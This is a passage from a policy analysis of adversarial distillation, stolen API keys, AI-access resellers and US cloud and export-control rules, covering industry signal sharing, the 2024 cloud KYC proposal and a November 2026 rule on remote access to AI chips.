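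### When the verified customer is the victim

Stricter identity checks wouldn't have stopped these thefts, because the companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey were real customers and the thieves needed only their keys to use their accounts.

In May 2026, Microsoft sued a group that had used shell companies and forged government IDs to get past identity checks, according to internetcases (2026). Better document checks might have caught that group, but to catch someone using a stolen key, the provider has to notice that the account's behaviour has changed.

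Suppose an insurance firm normally sends 2,000 text requests each weekday, all from its two offices. A thief sells access to the firm's key, and the buyers add 500 image requests a day from other addresses. The account's total rises by only 25%, so an alert set at double the usual volume wouldn't go off. But the firm has never requested an image before, so the change is easy to spot. If the buyers sent text requests instead, the provider would have to rely on the new addresses and hours, and the firm's own traffic could look much the same if it moved to a new server.

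The provider can then look up whom to call in its customer records. Once the firm confirms that the image requests aren't its own, replacing the key cuts off everyone who was using the stolen copy, although the firm's own software will also stop working until somebody installs the new key.

As of February 2025, Microsoft emailed customers when it confirmed abuse and usually let them explain or fix the problem before taking further action. It kept prompts and answers for up to 30 days to detect abuse. Approved customers could turn this monitoring off, and Microsoft then stored none of their prompts or answers, so a key stolen from one of them would have been especially valuable to a reseller.

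Customers can do more than the provider to prevent credential theft. Microsoft advises them to change keys regularly, set alerts for unusual activity and use modern sign-in methods. Credentials that expire after an hour are of little use to resellers who sell access by the month.

### Pooling signals between companies

Companies that each see only part of a campaign can share what they find. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already share information about distillation, and CNAS wants to extend this to cloud platforms and aggregators, probably through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers. xAI wasn't a member in June, and CNAS thinks leaving out any major American developer would create a gap. For smaller developers, CNAS suggests published guidance from a federal standards centre.

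Its model is the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, whose members exchange hashes of terrorist images and videos. A hash is a short code computed from a file. Identical files give the same hash, so a company can recognise a video that another member has reported without that member having to send it.

Matching hashes works less well for prompts. With a standard hash, changing one word changes the whole code, and distillers vary their wording. A fixed instruction, like the one Alibaba added to its requests, would match at every company that hashed that part of the text separately, but the requests that Moonshot forwarded from Kimi's users would rarely match anything. CNAS proposes also looking for similar hashes. That requires a different kind of hash, which gives similar texts similar codes and therefore reveals more about what they contain.

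Hashing also protects some kinds of information poorly. IPv4 addresses, which are still very common, have only about 4.3 billion possible values, so a computer can quickly hash them all and find the one that matches a given hash. Someone with a list of known email addresses can identify hashed emails the same way. Companies can prevent outsiders from doing this by adding a secret to the calculation, but every member that knows the secret can still do it.

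Matching prompts don't prove wrongdoing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief: Adversarial Distillation* (2026) distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation, and either could produce matches. Ordinary benchmarking would also produce some of the clearest matches in the database, because a researcher comparing models sends exactly the same questions to every company.

How companies respond to a match matters even more. In an invented example, 100,000 honest customers each use the same four providers, and each provider wrongly flags 1% of them, independently of the others. If the providers don't share flags, about 3,940 customers lose at least one provider, but nearly all of them keep the other three. If all four providers close an account whenever any one of them flags it, the same 3,940 customers lose all four.

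If the providers instead act only when at least two of them have independently flagged a customer, about 59 honest customers lose access. The real number would be higher, since someone with unusual habits is likely to look suspicious to several providers. It would still be much lower than 3,940, as long as one provider's flag doesn't prompt others to add their own. However, a reseller who uses only one provider would never get a second flag and so would keep access.

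Information about stolen keys may be the easiest for companies to share. According to Microsoft's complaint, some defendants ran proxies that used stolen credentials for Google's cloud and other companies' AI services. If Microsoft had passed on a proxy's address, the other companies could have searched their logs for requests from it and warned more victims, without any company needing to see a customer's text.

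### Legal doubts and privacy

American companies hesitate to share more partly because of two areas of law. Antitrust law limits agreements between competitors, and an agreement among the largest AI developers about which customers to suspect could look like a joint boycott. CNAS thinks regulators can settle this concern fairly easily. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information shouldn't raise antitrust concerns, because the information is technical and doesn't include prices. Congress wrote a similar protection into a 2015 law.

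Distillation doesn't fit that framework well because it usually involves misusing a commercial service rather than breaking into a network. A report about stolen keys would fit much better. CNAS therefore wants the two agencies to issue new guidance that covers signals of distillation.

The Stored Communications Act restricts when a service may disclose its customers' communications and records. One exception allows disclosure to protect the "rights or property of the provider", but it's unsettled whether this covers sharing across an industry. The wording seems to fit a company defending itself better than one helping a competitor. The Act is also stricter about giving customer records to the government than to private companies, so records such as network addresses should be easier to share within the industry than anything derived from a prompt. It's hard to say whether a hash of a prompt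 counts as content.

Guidance wouldn't remove all the risk. CNAS acknowledges that guidance could clarify the existing exceptions but not expand them, and a court hearing a customer's lawsuit wouldn't have to agree with the agencies.

Pooling records across companies raises privacy concerns however courts read the Act. CNAS would exclude personal information about legitimate users, but a company shares a signal when it doesn't yet know whether the user is legitimate. Even without any text, records from several companies could show that a particular law firm had started using AI heavily, or that a journalist had accounts under two names. People might never learn that they were in the database, so they would need a way to find out and challenge their entries.

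These objections are strongest against sharing prompts or lists of suspected people. They are much weaker against sharing a short-lived list of proxy addresses and fixed instructions, which each company checks against its own logs before investigating for itself. Sharing only this list would miss many resellers, but companies could defend it most easily to their customers.

An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai treats the White House's call for information-sharing as part of a coordinated new round of technology controls, carried out "in the name of distillation". That reading is understandable because the companies and the American government cooperate closely, but a provider would have reason to share the address of a proxy that uses stolen keys regardless of what its government wanted.

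### Sanctions on intermediaries

CNAS also proposes that the US government deter relays, and foreign aggregators that carry distillation traffic, by adding them to the Commerce Department's Entity List, with a presumption that the department will refuse licences to supply them. Since a listed operator can reopen under a new name, American providers would also get guidance to look closely at any new intermediary that shares staff, servers or payment channels with a listed one.

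When CNAS wrote in June 2026, the export rules didn't cover cloud computing or answers from a model's API. Putting a relay on the list might therefore damage its reputation and create screening duties without forbidding an American company to answer its requests.

CNAS recommends that the president declare a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to close the gap quickly. The order could ban Americans from providing AI services to named foreign companies. A harsher version would freeze a company's assets and extend to its subsidiaries. CNAS recommends starting with an asset freeze for intermediaries and only the service ban for Chinese AI developers, whose assets would be frozen if they continued. It also asks Congress for permanent powers through H.R. 8283 and the Remote Access Security Act.

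Such an order would bind only Americans and people on American territory. A relay paid through Alipay and running on servers in Hong Kong might have no American assets to freeze. It would still need American models, but it gets them through accounts in other people's names, so a provider that checked its customers against the sanctions list would not find it. Sanctions should work better against an aggregator with a registered company and a public brand, or against a group like Alibaba with a large international business. They could also hurt the honest customers of a foreign aggregator whose main fault was weak identity checks.

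Uren doubts that America can beat the distillation ecosystem. Microsoft has had somewhat more encouraging results against other kinds of cybercrime. In 2023 it acted against Storm-1152, a Vietnam-based business that had created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts, and Microsoft says fraudulent sign-ups fell by about 60%. Storm-1152 resembled the merchants who supply relays with accounts, so cutting off a large supplier may achieve more than closing relays one at a time.

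Persistence also seems to matter. Microsoft sent hosting companies more than 238,000 notices about servers running pirated copies of Cobalt Strike, a security-testing tool that criminals use in attacks. According to Microsoft, the average number of servers fell by 68%, and their average lifespan dropped from 49 days to 18. Notices may work less well against relays, because a hosting company can easily recognise an attack server as criminal, while a server that forwards questions to Claude may be legal where it is located.

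## The 2024 US proposal to identify foreign cloud customers

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and to make their foreign resellers do the same. A company that can't buy access to an American model can rent American chips to train or run its own. The cloud provider is selling computing time, so it has no prompts to examine, and a reseller can stand between the provider and the real user, much as a relay does.

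The proposal would have created records of who rented the servers, but foreign resellers would have held many of those records. It would have done more to help investigators than to keep Chinese companies from renting servers, and the Commerce Department doesn't appear to have ever put it into force.

### How banks deal with other banks' customers

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, explain that KYC in banking requires American banks to identify customers and their beneficial owners, examine risky customers more closely, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity to the government. Regulators didn't enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and compliance was low until they fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers split their money into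 smaller amounts to avoid being reported. This practice, called structuring, is now a crime.

Correspondent banking is the closest equivalent to resale. For example, a bank in Nairobi with no US branch might open an account with a bank in New York and use it to send dollars for its own customers. The New York bank (the correspondent) then moves money for people who deal only with the Nairobi bank (the respondent).

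Under the *Guidance on Correspondent Banking Services* (2016) from FATF, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, the New York bank has to check the Nairobi bank's reputation, controls and quality of supervision, among other things. It doesn't have to check each of the Nairobi bank's customers. It then monitors the transactions, and if one looks unusual, it asks the Nairobi bank about the payment and possibly about the customer behind it.

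Many banks worried that regulators expected more. According to the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, banks cited rising costs and uncertainty about their customers' customers among the main reasons for cutting back these relationships. FATF warns that when banks drop whole countries or classes of customer, money can move into less regulated channels. A cloud provider that feared penalties for its resellers' mistakes might also drop those resellers, which could leave honest start-ups in Kenya without servers.

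The comparison with banking is imperfect because a cross-border payment generally carries the names of the sender and the recipient, whereas a reseller's customer can use a server for months without the cloud provider receiving the customer's name.

### Counting chip-hours

Egan and Heim proposed know-your-customer (KYC) checks for customers who rent enough computing power to train a leading model. They suggested initially setting the threshold at roughly the amount used for GPT-4, whose training cost an estimated $50 million, and reviewing it regularly. Only a handful of models would have reached that threshold in 2023.

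They preferred this to banning Chinese customers from the cloud altogether. The United States can't take back chips exported to China, but a cloud provider can cut off access to rented chips at any time and can see how much each customer uses them.

Clouds charge by the chip-hour, meaning one chip for one hour, and can convert chip-hours into a total number of calculations. Suppose, with invented figures, that the threshold is 10²⁵ calculations and that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ a second:

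4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10¹⁸ calculations per chip-hour

10²⁵ ÷ (1.44 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 6.9 million chip-hours

A customer with 10,000 chips would reach the threshold in about 29 days. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold, which this customer would reach after about 14 and 23 days. As with prompts split across providers, a customer who spread the work evenly over three clouds wouldn't trigger a warning at any of them.

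Egan and Heim recognise this risk and want clouds to share information about such customers. They also note that developers prefer to train on one closely connected cluster, and that renting one large enough usually means negotiating with a sales team. Splitting the work is therefore harder than splitting a bank deposit.

Under their scheme, a cloud provider would ask a large customer for incorporation papers, the names of its directors and beneficial owners, the purpose of the work, and details of anyone the customer sublets the chips to. The provider would report high-risk customers to the government. Possible signs of risk include an unclear source of funding, large data transfers to a country of concern, and a director affiliated with a research institution there, though this last sign would also fit many ordinary academics.

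Egan and Heim admit that a cloud provider can't easily check what a customer is doing. The provider knows the type of chip and the number of hours, but confidentiality terms keep it from examining the customer's work, and some services make this technically impossible. Heavy use doesn't show that a customer is training a model, because answering users' questions with one can also keep thousands of chips busy. Total use is only a rough guide to a model's size, because developing a model can take two to four times as much computing as the final training run.

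Resale makes the total even harder to interpret. A reseller with 500 small customers could cross the threshold without any of them training a large model.

### What Commerce proposed

The proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024), was based on two presidential orders. Donald Trump's order of January 2021 told the Commerce Department to make cloud providers identify their foreign customers, because hackers rent American servers, attack from them and quickly move to others. Joe Biden's order of October 2023 added the duties on foreign resellers and the requirement to report the training of large AI models.

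The proposed identification rules covered far more customers than Egan and Heim's scheme because they applied to every foreign customer, even one on a free trial. Before opening an account, a cloud provider would have to collect the customer's name, address, payment details, email address, phone number and the places from which they would use the service. It would then have to verify the customer's identity. If the customer was a company, the provider would also have to identify every individual who exercised substantial control over it or owned at least 25% of it. The provider would have to keep these records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

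The proposed rule would have exempted accounts whose holders and beneficial owners were all "US persons". A company incorporated in Delaware counts as a US person, but the cloud provider would still have had to check its owners. A person in Shenzhen therefore couldn't have avoided identification just by setting up an American company.

The proposed rule covered services on which customers can run their own software, so it would probably have left out a company that sells only answers from a model. It did cover small rented servers, and the American companies that hosted the 304 relays Team Cymru studied would have had to identify any foreign customers who rented those servers.

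Foreign resellers would have to follow the same identification rules, and the American cloud provider would have to make sure they did. The provider would give the Commerce Department a list of its foreign resellers, certify their procedures every year and hand over a reseller's written procedures within ten days of a request. If it found evidence that a reseller wasn't checking customers, it would have to take steps to close the reseller's account. If it knew that the reseller hadn't fixed the problem, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days. This duty would also apply to a provider that deliberately avoided the facts, because the proposal's definition of knowledge includes doing so.

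These duties are similar to a correspondent bank's. The cloud provider would examine the reseller's checks without repeating them, and it wouldn't routinely receive the names of verified customers. Its annual report would include the number of customers and some details of accounts whose holders the reseller couldn't verify.

Cloud providers would automatically have to report a customer's name to Commerce only when the customer trains a large model. The report would also give the expected number of calculations, the training dates and the developer's security practices. Commerce put off setting the technical threshold for what counts as a large model.

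Reporting a training run would not stop it. The Commerce Department could separately order cloud providers to restrict a foreign customer or a whole country, but only in response to malicious cyber activity, and providers would have at least 180 days to comply. The proposed rule did not bar customers simply for being Chinese.

### A purchase through Bangkok

Suppose a company in Shenzhen rents American servers from a reseller in Bangkok. Without the proposed rule, the American cloud provider knows the reseller's name, its payments and how many chip-hours it uses. The table shows what each party would have known or done under the proposal.

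| Situation | Reseller | American cloud | Commerce |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company runs a small chatbot and gives its real name | Verifies and records its name and owners | Sees the server use on the reseller's account | Learns nothing about the company |
| It trains a model large enough to report | Reports the training within 15 days | Forwards the report within 30 days of the transaction | Learns the company's name and the size of the training run |
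| It trains the same model with forged papers | Records and reports a false name | Forwards the false name | Learns about the training run but not who is behind it |
| The reseller checks nobody | Has no reliable record | Has to act if it finds evidence of this | May learn of the problem from the cloud |

If the company both signed a contract and started training on March 1, the reseller's report would be due by March 16 and the cloud provider's by March 31. With the 10,000 chips from the earlier example, training would finish around March 30, so Commerce might find out only afterwards. If the company signed the contract earlier, Commerce would have more warning, because the agreement to train a model is also a reportable transaction.

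The report would still be useful if the customer's name was false, because forged identity documents don't hide the use of 10,000 chips. The Commerce Department would know that someone had trained a large model and could investigate who had paid for it.

The proposal is less clear about chains of resellers. If the Bangkok company sold servers to a dealer who resold them, the company would have to identify the dealer. It's uncertain whether the dealer would have to identify its own customers, because Commerce's explanation describes a foreign reseller as a company with an account at an American cloud.

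### Chinese tenders for American servers

In August 2024, Reuters reported that at least 11 Chinese organisations had sought restricted American technology or cloud services. The report, which VOA carried as *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud, rivals to access US chips, AI*, was based on a review of more than 50 public tender documents from the previous year. Four of the organisations named AWS and dealt with it through Chinese intermediaries.

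Reuters' *List of Chinese entities who have turned to the cloud* includes Shenzhen University, which spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an AWS account with access to Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips. The United States didn't allow companies to export these chips to China. It also lists a state-backed centre for chip-design software that spent 600,000 yuan on an overseas AWS account to use Claude 3, and Sichuan University, which bought 40 million tokens for OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud from a local supplier.

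These buyers named themselves in public documents, so an honest reseller could have identified them easily. But the rule wouldn't have stopped the purchases, and most were far too small to trigger a training report. Shenzhen University's account cost less than a thousandth of the estimated price of training GPT-4.

The largest tender came from an institute of the University of Science and Technology of China, which wanted 500 servers with eight A100 chips each. A supplier won the contract, but Reuters couldn't determine which cloud provided the servers. Commerce put the university on its Entity List the following month. Commerce would most have wanted to know about this kind of customer, but the rule would have applied only if the servers came from an American cloud.

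Some of the other evidence is weaker. Zhejiang Lab, a research institute, said it hadn't gone through with its planned AWS purchase. A college in Fujian paid 85,000 yuan for an account that would supposedly give it access to more than 4,000 A100s, but AWS said the contract was mostly for skills training and that no restricted chips were used. AWS is probably right that this wasn't a serious purchase of computing power, because at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, 85,000 yuan would have paid for 4,000 chips for about an hour and a half.

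Reuters reported that such access broke no American rules, which fits the earlier Commerce advice quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Commerce now says companies have been barred since 2023 from exporting advanced chips to third countries to provide computing for Chinese companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). It's still unclear whether the purchases in the tenders were legal, because Reuters didn't list where the servers were.

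A cloud provider could also search Chinese procurement databases for tenders that name it and ask the intermediaries about the contracts it found. This check would take little effort and wouldn't depend on resellers, but it would work only while buyers kept naming the provider, and the publicity gave them a reason to stop.

### Cost, privacy and false papers

Commerce estimated that the rule would cost American companies between about $270,000 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mainly because Commerce didn't know how many companies resell cloud services, so it used figures from 25 to 1,837 affected companies. It also assumed that each company would check only 100 to 1,000 new accounts a year, at $39 per account. That number of accounts seems far too low for the largest cloud providers. A provider that checked a million new customers at $39 each would spend $39 million. The estimate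 also leaves out foreign resellers' compliance costs.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called KYC costly, especially for small businesses, and ineffective at reducing abuse on a large scale. It wanted the government to promote better detection of abuse instead. The proposal partly allowed for this by letting cloud providers with good anti-abuse programmes apply for an exemption from the identification rules, though not from the training reports. The Department of Commerce refused to exempt small companies automatically, arguing that attackers could exploit such companies.

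Tim Fist, then a fellow at CNAS, asked in *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* (Welch, 2024) how easily customers could fake their identity. He wrote that anyone who can pay for a frontier training run can also afford false documents and shell companies. Egan and Heim answer that so few customers need this much computing power that the government could investigate each one. This is convincing for customers who deal directly with an American cloud provider, but less so for those who go through a reseller.

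Fist also doubted that a French AI laboratory would want its American cloud provider, often a direct competitor, to track what kinds of models it was developing. He suggested using hardware that can confirm facts about a computing job without revealing the code or data. The i2Coalition, an industry group, argued in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that cloud providers should be able to rely on customers' own statements about their models. That would protect honest customers' secrets with little burden, but a customer hiding a training run would probably sign a false statement.

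Other governments also had reason to object because the rule would let Washington cut off foreign customers at its own discretion. Allison and Triolo describe a report to President Macron in which French experts warned that the American plans could "reinforce American dominance" in AI. Allison and Triolo suggest that developers could report to their own governments, which would share selected information with each other, while cloud providers would only confirm that a report existed. This would answer much of the French objection, but it would do little about Chinese developers unless Beijing took part, and they expect getting Beijing to do so to be the main difficulty.

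### What became of the proposal

Commerce did not issue a final rule in 2024, though Allison and Triolo had expected one by the end of that year and thought complaints were unlikely to stop it. On January 20, 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order, which had called for the reseller duties and training reports. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025. Commerce doesn't appear to have finalised or formally withdrawn the rule since.

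In November 2026, Commerce instead issued an export rule that requires a licence when a data centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, even through an intermediary, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

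## The November 2026 US rule on remote access to AI chips

Since November 19, 2026, companies that supply advanced AI chips to data centres outside the United States have had to find out who will use the chips. A supplier needs a licence if it knows a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or any of more than 20 other countries under US arms embargoes. Hong Kong counts as part of China under the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

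The rule should make it much harder for a large Chinese company to rent thousands of chips abroad, in its own name or through a subsidiary. It is weaker against a reseller with many small customers, because the reseller may be the only one who knows who they are. It also depends on a disputed reading of the Commerce Department's powers.

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it (BIS, 2026). WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue it. BIS is accepting comments until mid-January 2027, so some details may change.

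### How much computing power counts

The threshold is 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance" (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform in a second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. "Aggregate" means that BIS adds up the figures for all the chips in a group. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

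1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A data centre therefore crosses the threshold with 758 H100s, a figure National Law Review also gives, or with 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s. A cluster of 758 H100s is small. It draws about 1.1 megawatts, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling, whereas BIS told exporters in May 2025 guidance to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts.

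TPP measures how fast the chips can work, so the length of the rental doesn't affect it. A company that rented 757 H100s for years would stay under the threshold. At the per-chip speed assumed for the 10,000-chip customer in the earlier example, 757 chips would take about 382 days to perform 10²⁵ calculations, compared with 29 days for 10,000 chips. A developer that needed a year for each training run would probably fall behind its competitors.

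Most of the purchases in the Chinese tenders that Reuters found in 2024 were far below this threshold. The University of Science and Technology of China's tender for 4,000 A100s would exceed it, at about 20 million TPP, but the rule would apply only if the servers were outside the United States. National Law Review points out that chips in an American data centre haven't been exported, so the rule as written doesn't cover them. The 2024 proposal would have required identity checks on foreigners who rented those chips.

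It's less clear whether BIS adds together the computing power of unrelated customers. If ten Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s at one data centre, the total is 15.8 million TPP, but each company has only about 1.6 million. According to WilmerHale, BIS counts the access that covered companies receive at a data centre, which suggests a combined total. Katten advises data centres to track the computing power they allocate to each customer group, which would make more sense if each group had its own limit. The regulation refers to "companies" in the plural, so a cautious data centre would use the combined total.

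### Who counts as a Chinese customer

The rule covers a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a listed country. A Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba therefore counts as Chinese, much as it does under Anthropic's 50% rule. BIS has applied the same test to direct chip exports since November 2023, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026).

Suppliers must also ask about "direct or indirect ownership or control" by people as well as companies in the listed countries, because BIS wants to stop companies from escaping the rule through restructurings and spin-offs. For example, a start-up might move its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore while a founder who still lives in Beijing owns 60% of it. The start-up has no Chinese headquarters and no parent company, but a data centre that answered honestly would have to report the founder's stake.

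Law firms describe the licence requirement differently. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says the requirement itself covers companies that individuals in China own or control. Katten and WilmerHale tie it to the headquarters of the company or its ultimate parent. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) is closer to Jones Day's reading, because BIS seems to include control as well as ownership in the ultimate-parent test. A data centre would need a licence to rent 1,000 H100s to the start-up under the broader reading, but might only have to disclose the founder's stake under the narrower one.

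The rule can also cover a customer with no Chinese owners. BIS says in the preamble that it covers a data centre's customer who trains AI models for a Chinese company, takes part in training them or provides models to such a company. Anthropic's ownership rule wouldn't stop the independent software firm in Kuala Lumpur from using Claude to write code for its client in Shenzhen. But if the firm rented 1,000 H100s to train a model for that client, the data centre would need a licence. The firm's ownership records wouldn't show the client, so the data centre would have to ask what the chips were for.

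Splitting the work between sites doesn't avoid the licence requirement if the data centres are linked, meaning they share resources and balance workloads as a single system. If three linked data centres each provide 300 H100s to the same Chinese group, the total is 14.2 million TPP and the access needs a licence. Three unconnected data centres with unrelated operators would each stay below the threshold, and the operators would have no reason to know about each other. A customer might connect the three with its own software, and it's unclear whether BIS would then count them as linked.

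A data centre that bought its chips legally also needs a licence if it later starts serving covered companies above the threshold. BIS treats the new use as a transfer of the chips, even though nobody has moved them. According to WilmerHale, the licence requirement applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the chips, and there is no exception for American companies' data centres abroad.

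### What suppliers must ask

A supplier must obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers and be able to show it to BIS. In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable. If the data centre refuses to answer or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes the supplier knows about a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead.

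The presumption removes one reason for suppliers not to ask who is renting the chips. Without it, a supplier with a careless customer could truthfully claim not to know.

But a refusal is weak evidence that a data centre has hidden Chinese customers. A data centre in Frankfurt, for example, may refuse because it has promised several banks that it will keep their names confidential, and it could lose its supply of chips without having served a Chinese company. It might be able to satisfy the supplier with a statement from an independent auditor, though the legal analyses don't establish whether BIS would accept one.

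False answers are a bigger problem for enforcement, because a supplier that receives complete and plausible forged papers has no obvious warning sign. The presumption should therefore work better against careless data centres than against dishonest ones.

When a supplier ships chips without a licence, it must also warn the recipient in writing that serving covered companies above the threshold would require a licence. The supplier has to keep a record of the notice, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). A data centre that has received the notice can't easily claim later that it didn't know about the requirement, but BIS still doesn't learn who the data centre's customers are.

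BIS automatically receives a Chinese customer's name only when someone relies on the rule's exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that suggests products in an online shop. The exemption covers computing power used solely for these systems, and anyone relying on it must report the Chinese company's name, the amount of computing power and the checks performed. BIS therefore gets the most information about the customers it is least worried about. The data centre may also struggle to verify that a customer runs only recommender systems, since the same chips could be used to train a chatbot at other times.

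### A thousand chips in Singapore

Suppose a Singaporean-owned firm rents 1,000 H100s from a local data centre and sublets them in 100 lots of ten. The whole cluster has 15.8 million TPP, but whether the rule applies depends on how much of that reaches covered companies. If BIS adds up the TPP rented by all those companies, 75 lots would come to 11.9 million and 76 lots to just over 12 million. A single customer renting ten more chips could therefore make a licence necessary, and possibly only the Singaporean firm would know.

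If each customer group has its own limit, the data centre would need a licence only if one group controlled at least 76 lots.

| Party | What it needs to know | Records that could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip supplier | Whether the data centre checks its customers, and whether any are under Chinese ownership or control | The data centre's answers and supporting documents |
| Data centre | Who owns the Singapore firm, and how many of its chips go to covered companies | The rental contract, ownership papers, chip allocations and network traffic |
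| Singapore firm | Who owns each of its 100 customers, and whom they are working for | Subletting contracts, payments, login records and the dates of each rental |

The data centre's legal duty is clearer than the Singapore firm's, because the firm rents access and may never possess the chips. It is uncertain whether the data centre must also ask about the firm's customers, since the required questions concern the data centre's own customers and the firm's may not count. But the rule also covers access through an intermediary, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A data centre that knew about the subletting and didn't ask for the names of the firm's customers would be taking a considerable risk.

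Katten lists an opaque reseller or broker among the arrangements that can trigger the licence requirement. It recommends contracts that forbid resale to covered companies and let the data centre inspect records and suspend service. Such contracts are probably the most practical way to identify a reseller's customers, although an honest reseller may not want to show the list to a data centre that could approach those customers directly.

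Some data centres may simply drop resellers, as some banks have dropped correspondent banking clients. A start-up that needs ten chips might then find that data centres deal only with customers who want several hundred.

Network traffic could help expose a single large customer posing as many small ones. Chips that train one model together have to exchange a lot of data, and they usually start and stop at the same time. If 80 supposedly unrelated lots of chips behave this way together, the same customer is probably using them all. The data centre's operator could see this from traffic volumes without reading the data. But the operator wouldn't learn who the customer was, and the method wouldn't detect 80 Chinese companies that really were separate.

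BIS can also ask questions when new chips arrive, because the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use. BIS thinks these countries present a high risk of diversion. Recipients with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt, but their suppliers must file monthly reports listing the parties, products and quantities. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that the reports must name end users other than the main recipient. It's unclear whether someone who rents the chips counts as an end user.

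The US government reportedly wanted to put Megaspeed on a special entity list. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) mentions the company only in passing, citing TechCrunch, and doesn't describe who used its chips, so it gives too little detail to judge whether the new checks would have made a difference.

According to the same article, Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and electricity use. These records could reveal undeclared chips or chips that had been removed from the data centre, but they wouldn't identify who was renting the chips.

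### The February deadline

Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to covered companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". An operator that applies in January needs BIS to decide quickly to meet the deadline. BIS will review applications case by case, so having a Chinese customer doesn't automatically lead to refusal.

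WilmerHale notes that BIS doesn't identify the legal prohibition that these licences would lift. Katten points out that BIS suggests in the preamble that operators serving recommender systems will also need a licence after 90 days, although the regulation exempts them.

BIS says a 2023 control already applies when a covered company is the main user of a data centre, with more than half of its computing power. A company can meet one test without meeting the other. If a Chinese company rents 60 of a data centre's 100 H100s, it has less than 1 million TPP but is the main user. If it rents 1,000 of 100,000 H100s, it uses only 1% of the chips but exceeds the new threshold.

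BIS encourages companies that broke the older control to report themselves. This is awkward for data centres, many of which had understood that renting to Chinese companies was legal. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements "contestable", and Katten recommends consulting a lawyer before reporting.

### Does the rule cover paid access to a model?

The rule doesn't appear to restrict ordinary API access to a model that runs in the United States. The new control applies to chips in foreign data centres, so it doesn't cover a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary that pays for API access to a model running in Virginia.

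The rule is less clear when the model runs abroad, because BIS includes customers who are "providing SI models to" a covered company. (SI, short for "super intelligence", is the government's current term for AI.) This could mean only handing over a trained model, or also answering requests through an API. Katten and Jones Day both describe this part of the rule without saying which meaning applies.

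The broad reading would be difficult to apply. If an American provider ran its model on 50,000 H100s in Norway and a Singapore subsidiary of Tencent accounted for 0.1% of the work, the subsidiary's share would be equivalent to 50 chips, far below the threshold. But if BIS counted the whole cluster because the same model serves everyone, a single Chinese customer could trigger the requirement. The threshold fits the narrow reading better, since someone who buys a model's answers doesn't control any of the chips.

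BIS's earlier advice also supports the narrow reading. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS hasn't historically treated foreigners' use of software on an American server as an export, provided they can't download the software. Wiley thinks the November rule narrows that position without entirely overturning it.

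The government's June 2026 order on Fable and Mythos treated API access as a controlled "release" of technology, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order conflicted with three Bureau of Industry and Security opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that were still on the bureau's website. The Commerce Department has lifted the order, but providers can't be sure it won't issue another one.

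### Did Commerce have the authority?

The most serious legal objection is that BIS has the power to control exports of goods, software and technology, but renting out a chip is a service. BIS had advised since 2009 that providing computing power was not subject to the export regulations.

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit authority over foreigners' access to controlled technology through the internet or cloud services. The House of Representatives passed the bill on January 12, 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), but it had not become law when BIS issued the rule. Like H.R. 8283, it will have to be reintroduced if the current Congress doesn't pass it. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the additional power. Anyone who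 challenges the rule in court could use that support against the bureau.

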